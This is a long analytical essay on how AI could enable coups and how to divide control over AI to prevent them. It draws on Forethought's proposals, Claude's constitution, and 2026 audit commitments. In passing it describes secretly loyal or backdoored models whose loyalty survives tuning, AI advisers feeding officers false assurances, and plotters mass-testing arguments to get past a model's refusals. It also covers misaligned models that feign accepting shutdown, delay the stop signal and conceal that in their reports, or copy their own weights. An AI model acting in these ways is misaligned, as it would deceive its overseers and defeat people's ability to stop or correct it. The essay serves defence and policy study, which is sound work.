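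Plotters already try to convince commanders, without AI, that their peers support a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which plotters gather the top commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander may take the others' silence for consent. An AI adviser could give the same false assurance without a meeting where someone might object.

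A shared adviser also makes it harder for officers to check what they hear. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the coup has broad support, and will join only if he becomes more than 80 percent sure. He phones five colleagues, who all say that it does. If each reached that view independently, and each report was three times as likely if the support was real as if it wasn't, he should now be about 98 percent sure. But if all five were repeating the same adviser, their reports count as only one piece of evidence, and he should be about 43 percent sure. If he doesn't know that they share a source, he might join a coup he would otherwise have stayed out of.

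The scenario assumes that officers trust the adviser a great deal, but many would probably want to hear from their own superiors before accepting that the government had fallen. The adviser also answers each officer privately, unlike a radio broadcast, so it could coordinate them only if they knew that most of their colleagues relied on it too.

The military in this scenario had several suppliers, but this offered little protection because most people chose the same one. A rival adviser could have contradicted the false message only if enough officers already consulted it regularly.

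### Separate contractors with a common source

A government can also depend on one AI developer without buying from it directly. Davidson and colleagues point out that if one developer's AI is much better at designing weapons, every defense contractor may have to use it to stay competitive. That AI could then put the same secret loyalty or deliberate weakness into products from companies that appear independent.

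A shared weakness could also arise by accident. If an AI system designs equipment in a hurry, it may reuse the same software in many products, and one flaw could let an attacker into most of them. Davidson says in the interview that weapons makers today would have to collude to turn a military's equipment against the state, and would still need soldiers to operate it. If one developer's AI designed and operated all the equipment, that developer would not need other companies or soldiers.

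### How few failures could disable every institution

An institution can look for such weak points by listing what each counterweight depends on. Suppose the army, police and courts can check one another, and each needs an AI model and a cloud service to work:

| Institution | AI model | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Army | A | X |
| Police | B | X |
| Courts | A | Y |

An institution can't work if it loses either its model or its cloud, but no single failure disables all three institutions. If model A fails, the police can still work, and if cloud X fails, the courts can still work.

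However, two failures can be enough to disable all three institutions. Losing A disables the army and the courts, and losing X disables the police. Losing A and B, or X and Y, would also disable all three. Mathematicians call each of these pairs a hitting set, a group that includes at least one dependency of every institution. The smallest hitting set in this example has two members.

Suppose the police replace model B with model A, perhaps because A works better. The smallest hitting set then has only one member, because losing A disables all three institutions. If each model and cloud has an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a crisis, the chance of losing all three rises from about 0.7 percent to about 5.2 percent.

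The police might not notice anything wrong with this decision. They still need one model and one cloud, so their own chance of failure is the same. The change even lowers the chance that at least one institution fails, from about 19 to 14 percent, because fewer things can go wrong. Someone would have to examine the three institutions together to see the added danger. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) make a similar point in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*: approving AI agents one by one does not show that the group is safe. They used a small model worked out by hand and did not run an experiment.

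This method can overestimate how safe the institutions are, because an unlisted dependency can shrink the smallest hitting set but never enlarge it. For example, if one developer's AI built both A and B, a hidden loyalty in that AI could disable all three institutions even before the police switch. The list should therefore include both the models and whatever built them.

### Four ways to equip the counterweights

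The hitting set shows how many failures a plotter needs, but not how likely those failures are. Suppose a base model has a 4 percent chance of containing a hidden fault, such as a secret loyalty, and tuning it (training it further for a particular job) has a 4 percent chance of adding another. Either fault would stop an institution from resisting a coup.

| Arrangement | Chance that no institution resists |
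|---|---|
| All three use one model, tuned once | 7.8% |
| All three use one base model, tuned separately for each | 4.0% |
| Each uses a model from a different developer | 0.05% |
| Two use one model, tuned once, and the third can act without AI | 3.9% |

The third figure assumes that the developers' faults are independent. The fourth assumes that the people in the institution without AI would stand aside half the time, whatever happened to the other two institutions.

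Tuning the copies separately helps only against faults that tuning introduces. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could design a secretly loyal model to keep its loyalty through later tuning. Three systems could then have different skills and manners but serve the same person. Tuning might remove a loyalty by accident, so the true figure could be lower than 4 percent, but a government shouldn't rely on this.

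Using models from different developers looks far safer, although experiments have found that such models often make the same mistakes. If a common cause, such as altered text in all three developers' training data, affected every model 1 percent of the time, the chance that no institution resists would rise from the 0.05 percent in the table to about 1 percent. That is still about a quarter of the figure for separately tuned copies. Developers with similar abilities could also supply systems that monitor each other, though Davidson and colleagues think this would not be possible if one developer were far ahead.

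If one institution can act without AI, no combination of model and cloud failures can disable all three. But the people in it may stand aside, as many do in coups. If they resisted 90 percent of the time instead of half, the figure in the last row would fall from 3.9 to 0.8 percent. If they still resisted only half the time, but the other two institutions used models from different developers with independent faults, the figure would fall to about 0.3 percent.

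The people in this institution have to keep practicing their work without AI. A police force that has always let AI direct its patrols can't learn to do without it on the night of a coup. Even with practice, the institution might be too weak to defeat AI-controlled weapons in a long fight. It could still help by delaying the plotters, like the human counterweights that Quinlivan describes. But if AI systems could run the country for the plotters, so that they didn't need anyone's acceptance, a short delay would be worth much less.

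### The case for a single model that refuses

A government might nevertheless be safer with one model everywhere. If that model reliably refused to help anyone seize power, it would refuse in every barracks and ministry. With several models, a plotter could keep asking until one agreed. If each model had an independent 10 percent chance of helping, a plotter would have a 41 percent chance of finding a willing one among five. A government could also test one model more thoroughly than five.

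This argument is strongest when the plotter needs only one willing model, for example to plan a coup or break into a network. It also requires that the plotter can't get a capable model somewhere else. If the plotter is trying to take over the army, police and courts, the models in all three institutions matter, but they don't all have to help. Davidson suggests in the interview that a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

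Suppose each of three institutions uses a different model, and each model independently has a 10 percent chance of helping the coup, a 30 percent chance of resisting it and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. The coup succeeds if at least one model helps and none resists, which has a probability of 0.7³ − 0.6³, or 12.7 percent. With one shared model the probability would be 10 percent, so using different models makes the coup slightly more likely to succeed.

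If each model instead has a 60 percent chance of resisting and a 30 percent chance of doing nothing, the coup's chance of success falls to 0.4³ − 0.3³, or 3.7 percent. With one shared model it would still be 10 percent. So, as with human counterweights, using different models protects well only if the ones that won't help the coup are fairly likely to resist it.

It is also hard to be sure that a model will always refuse. A plotter who sounds out an officer risks exposure, but one with a private copy of the model can test requests in secret. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters could use AI to search for arguments that the military's systems would accept, such as a legal loophole that human soldiers wouldn't take seriously. If one argument in 10,000 worked, plotters who tried 50,000 would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If every institution used the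 same model, that argument might work in all of them.

### Who can change what the model refuses

Anthropic tries to train its Claude models to refuse in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help with such a power grab even if Anthropic asks. It wants Claude to refuse to help with the most extreme attempts to seize control whatever the argument.

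*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, calls it striking that the document encourages such refusals rather than just permitting them. But the absolute rules restrict only what Claude itself does. They don't require it to resist anyone else's actions, so it can always comply by doing nothing. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining a task to taking drastic action on its own. This seems sensible, since people can deceive a model about what is happening, and many copies might make the same mistake. In the example above, however, this preference would often make Claude one of the systems that do nothing. Claude could still help lawful commanders resist, but it would first have to work out who they were.

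Anyone who can retrain Claude can also change how every copy responds, so a thousand copies are not as independent as a thousand people. Askell and colleagues give the final say on safety to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. If someone steals the model, or a group inside the company bypasses those processes, Claude should not treat that person or group as a legitimate authority. This could help against a rogue employee if Claude recognized what was happening, but it would help less if the company's leaders used the official process to change the model. Askell and colleagues say Anthropic has internal mechanisms to prevent this and hopes to make them easier for outsiders to trust.

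Anthropic doesn't want Claude to resist when a legitimate authority pauses or retrains it. This protects people from a model with bad values, but it also means a refusal by Claude lasts only until the people in charge retrain it. A customer could also get around a refusal by switching to another supplier's model, although the Pentagon needed about seven months to do so.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change and its first versions will contain mistakes. That is a good reason to keep it flexible, but flexibility would also help someone who wanted to weaken it. An essay in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution". A political constitution protects people by limiting the power of their rulers, and the essay argues that Anthropic's document does not set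 out to do this.

Some versions of a model may never have had these protections. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also has specialized models that don't fully fit it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that companies have often not put safeguards on the models they run internally. An executive who wanted help with a coup might therefore not have to persuade or retrain the public model.

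Someone outside the company could also alter a model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers attacks on training data by foreign powers, employees, misaligned AI systems or a combination of these. According to the LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a foreign state that subverted a widely used American model could gain considerable power over the United States without the country noticing. The more institutions used that model, the more the state would gain from a single successful attack.

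## Proposals for dividing control over AI

Forethought's 2025 paper contains the most detailed proposals for preventing people from using AI to seize power. AI companies and the US government have since announced their own safeguards. Many of these measures resemble coup-proofing and share its weakness, which is that the people they are meant to restrain could remove them.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could do this, but expects that many of the people who might seize power would try only if they happened to get an easy chance. A safeguard that takes months to dismantle could prevent that chance. This reasoning fits the view that coup plotters wait for good odds, but such a safeguard offers little protection against a leader who plans years ahead.

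### Several officials behind a military order

Forethought suggests two ways to prevent any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup. The first, which resembles counterbalancing, is to put junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted to use many of them would have to persuade human subordinates. The second, an expanded version of the two-person rule, is to let large groups of weapons act together but obey only orders that several senior people have approved. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

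Suppose 20 officers each control 5 percent of the weapons, and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing to join a coup. The plotters can expect to get about half the weapons, which may be plenty, since 150 men once took Gabon's capital. But the officers who refuse also have weapons and can resist. Suppose instead that five officials must all approve any order, and each has the same chance of refusing. The plotters then have only a 3 percent chance of getting their order through. But if they succeed, they get every weapon, and nobody else has any to resist with.

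The armed forces would have to build either arrangement into their weapons and command systems. The legislature would probably have to require this by law, because a head of state could cancel a policy.

The main drawback of joint approval is delay, and a country that fears a fast attack may drop the rule, as the Soviet Union dropped its commissars' veto in 1942. A country could require fewer approvals for using weapons against a foreign attacker than for any use at home. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human troops to deal with an insurrection. This ban would do little to weaken the country in a foreign war. But a president who wanted to use the weapons at home could describe opponents as foreign invaders, so independent teams would have to test how the weapons respond to such claims.

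Training military AI to obey the law leaves open who decides what the law means. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it defers completely to a court or committee, that body could award itself control of the government. Human soldiers would probably ignore such a ruling, but the AI would carry it out. If the AI interprets the rules for itself, plotters can search for loopholes. Forethought has no full solution but recommends testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible.

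Divided control can also entrench an incumbent. A head of state who can appoint and dismiss all five approvers can use the weapons against rivals with their formal consent. Including some approvers whom the head of state can't appoint or dismiss, such as a judge or an opposition legislator, would help.

### Independent developers behind military systems

Military buyers can create counterweights by using several suppliers of autonomous weapons. Forethought adds that these suppliers must also rely on different AI developers.

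The policy aims to prevent any one supplier's weapons from being enough for a coup. That may be difficult even with four equal suppliers, because each would provide a quarter of the weapons, and the plotters in Gabon numbered about a quarter as many men as the country's army. The other suppliers' weapons would therefore have to be close enough to use against the plotters, and controlled by people willing to do so.

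Buying and testing several systems costs more, and some units would get a worse system. The officials who buy the weapons could also undo the policy unintentionally by choosing the best product each time until one company had won every contract.

Forethought is more hopeful about contracts that limit how a government may use AI, because a government can't change the terms on its own. But the Pentagon got around Anthropic's limits by switching to suppliers that accepted all lawful uses. A limit in one supplier's contract protects little unless other suppliers insist on it too or a law requires it.

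### Separate duties inside an AI company

An AI company could divide the work of training a model, much as a ruler divides command of the troops around a palace. Forethought suggests that one team write the rules for the model's behavior, a second write general software for turning rules into training data, a third produce the data, and a fourth run the training. This would make it harder for someone on one team to plant a secret loyalty in the model. Several people would also review all the code, although two of them could still conspire.

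After training, the company can compute a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and keep copies of the code in several safe places. This can reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty somebody planted during training, because the weights would already contain it when the fingerprint was computed.

These controls would slow research, because researchers often retrain models as part of ordinary work and any retraining could remove safeguards. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power, which would exempt most small experiments from the extra requirement.

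The chief executive could merge the teams unless the board or a law prevented it. Automation could also end the separation in practice if copies of one AI model did the work of all four teams. Forethought therefore wants different groups of people to control the stages even after AI can do all the work.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Rival security agencies gave Saddam Hussein a way to learn of plots from someone other than the plotters, and auditors do the same for an AI company. Auditors need access to more than the finished model. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams that could read the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

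Ideally, auditors would also see the training code, the history of changes to it, and records of what researchers and their AI systems did. This access would expose trade secrets and create logs that a court could demand as evidence against the company. Even full access may not be enough if the company's AI has done far more research on hiding loyalties than the auditors have done on finding them. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have AI as capable as the company's own.

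Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are carrying out the accord. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls the accord "morally binding" and says that federal legislation could follow, but any of the companies could withdraw until it does.

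The companies also choose the auditors, which is a problem if the plotter is a chief executive. A security agency protects a ruler from the army because it does not depend on the generals. An auditor would need similar independence from the executives, perhaps by answering to board members the executives can't remove.

The accord may also be aimed at a different danger, that of an AI system acting on its own. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, the companies will announce a process for controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls could catch a system acting on its own, but they might miss an executive who used an AI system exactly as the company allowed, or a loyalty that stayed hidden until after deployment.

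### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company resemble the agents whom Iraq's Military Security Service placed throughout the army. They can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, but this is useful only if they can report them without the company's permission. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that American law require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing, audits, and limits on the pace of AI development. He also wants to limit how quickly AI can be used to build better AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

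The waiting period resembles a commissar's power to delay an order. It would give people time to look for a secret loyalty before the model could pass it on to its successor. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait. As with its evaluators, the company adopted this voluntarily and could abandon it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal safety team and outside auditor | The accord's six companies agreed to have both by 31 December 2026 |
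| Minimum standards for internal controls | The six companies committed to have them by 31 January 2027 |
| Compliance review by an independent board committee | The six companies "will aim" to hold one by 31 January 2027 |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic has begun working with them; a legal requirement is only a proposal |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days by law is only a proposal |

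A long wait could set a company far back in a race. If AI research sped up as much as Davidson thinks it might, a company that stopped work for 90 days would lose as much progress as now takes more than two years. The proposed wait would set the company back less, because it could keep working with its older models, but rivals would still gain on it.

Amodei wants a law partly because it would slow every American company at once. It would not slow Chinese companies, so he also calls for talks with China and continued export controls. He opposes a complete pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

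David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. A $2 million evaluation would add 0.1 percent to a $2 billion training budget but double a $2 million one.

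A legal exemption for small developers would answer much of this objection. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that people can download and alter. If the aim is to prevent a coup, the exemption seems reasonable as long as no army or ministry depends on the exempt models.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, as Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Strict European product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would do little to deter a coup, because the plotters would expect to control the courts that award damages.

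Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to regulate the pace of a race Anthropic is winning, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Government control would answer this objection, but if the government could block the training or release of a model, as Amodei suggests, a president could use that power to punish a company for refusing to help with something illegal. An independent regulator might resist such pressure, but two independent regulators complied when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

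### Stopping a system without its cooperation

For AI, the equivalent of duplicated command is a way to find out what a system is doing, and to stop it, without relying on the system itself. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control. The switch would be hard-coded, so it would work whether or not the AI had learned to obey it.

Microsoft has drafted a code that would require models to accept shutdown. Training a model to do this is probably cheaper than adding separate switches to every system, and it could help a great deal when a model has made a mistake. It is less reliable against a misaligned model that pretends to accept shutdown, or one whose secret loyalty makes it refuse at a crucial moment. Microsoft could also change the code, which is still a draft.

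A separate shutdown switch works only if the AI doesn't control the rest of the shutdown process. If the AI manages the network that carries the stop signal, it could delay the signal. If it also writes the report that confirms the shutdown, it could hide the delay. Data center staff could instead confirm the shutdown by checking an electricity meter that has no connection to the AI.

Officers also need an independent way to talk. In Forethought's scenario of a hacked military adviser, a commander could have discovered the adviser's lie by calling the capital on a radio or telephone that the adviser could not reach. Since AI can imitate voices, the officers would have to agree on code words in person beforehand. This requires little more than simple equipment and regular drills, but budget managers could easily let the system decay because it would seem useless in every year without a crisis.

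An off-switch can also help plotters, who could use it to disable the forces that would resist them. If any one of five people can use the switch, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of joining a plot, the plotters have a 23 percent chance of being able to use it. Requiring two of the five to act together reduces this to about 2 percent. Each force could also have its own switch with different holders, so plotters who controlled one switch could not disable every force.

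A head of state who held all the switches could shut down any force that refused an illegal order. Armies would also worry that an enemy might use the switches against them, much as American officers once worried that locks would disable their nuclear weapons. Fitting switches only to weapons stationed at home would reduce this risk, though plotters could then try to bring weapons from the front back to the capital.

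### Sharing access to powerful AI

If only one group has the most capable AI, nobody else may be able to resist it. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to share access, which resembles arming a counterweight, and wants governments to require this. How widely they should share depends on what the AI can do:

- **Strategy and persuasion.** The public should have access where possible. Otherwise, access should extend to groups such as auditors, employees and legislators from several parties.
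- **Hacking.** People who protect important systems should get access first, so that they can repair weaknesses before others exploit them.
- **AI research.** Employees in several teams and outside auditors should have access, so that no small group can plant a loyalty that others can't detect.
- **Weapons design.** Few people should have access, but several parts of government should supervise them.

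Dividing control over AI gives more people something dangerous, but it can still lower the risk of a takeover if the groups that share control can resist one another. Suppose each group with a powerful AI system has a 1 percent chance per year of using it to try to seize power. If only one group has such a system and half of its attempts would succeed, the yearly risk of a takeover is 0.5 percent. If ten groups have one, there is almost a 10 percent chance each year that at least one will try. But if the others can resist so well that only 2 percent of attempts succeed, the yearly risk falls to about 0.2 percent.

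If the AI helps its users make a deadly virus, but access to it doesn't help the other groups stop an outbreak, half of the attempts might still succeed. With ten groups, the yearly risk would then rise to about 5 percent. Sharing is therefore safer only when the other groups can use the same AI to defend themselves. Hacking is a mixed case because defenders can use the AI to find and fix weaknesses, but they need time to do it.

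In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could secure their software. This gave defenders a head start, but a private company chose who got it. A government making these choices could favor its own supporters. Either could entrench itself through a policy meant to spread power, which is a good reason to let several independent bodies choose.

Shared access is also easy to revoke. If a legislature uses a model on the developer's computers, the developer can cut it off by closing the account. A palace guard is similarly vulnerable when a rival controls its ammunition. Giving the legislature its own copy of the weights would reduce this risk, but each additional copy creates another opportunity for theft.

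### The case for a single project

Some people propose avoiding these problems by merging the leading American AI companies into one well-guarded project. It would not have to race against domestic rivals, so it could move more slowly and spend more on safety. Fewer people would have access to dangerous AI, and the project could concentrate its defenses against foreign spies and AI systems that might try to copy their own weights to outside computers.

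These advantages are considerable if the main danger is theft or misaligned AI built in a hurry. They are smaller if a foreign project is close behind, because the race would then continue between countries.

A single project would be much more dangerous if its own leaders wanted to seize power. Forethought warns that the project might know so much more than outsiders about hiding and detecting secret loyalties that nobody else could audit it properly. Without competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models. A fault in its AI could affect the whole government. Forethought recommends against such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

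If a government created such an AI project anyway, Forethought would want the legislature to approve the appointment and removal of its leaders, and courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments to oversee it. Several private companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them. The Quebec Agreement is a precedent for allied oversight. It gave the United States, Britain and Canada representatives on a joint committee for developing nuclear weapons during the Second World War. Allied representatives would be useful because the head of state could not dismiss them, although he could withhold information from them.

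The companies that adapted the models would add less protection, because they would all still depend on the same project. If the project's leaders cut them off, the companies would need their own researchers and computers to replace the models, and the merger might already have taken both.
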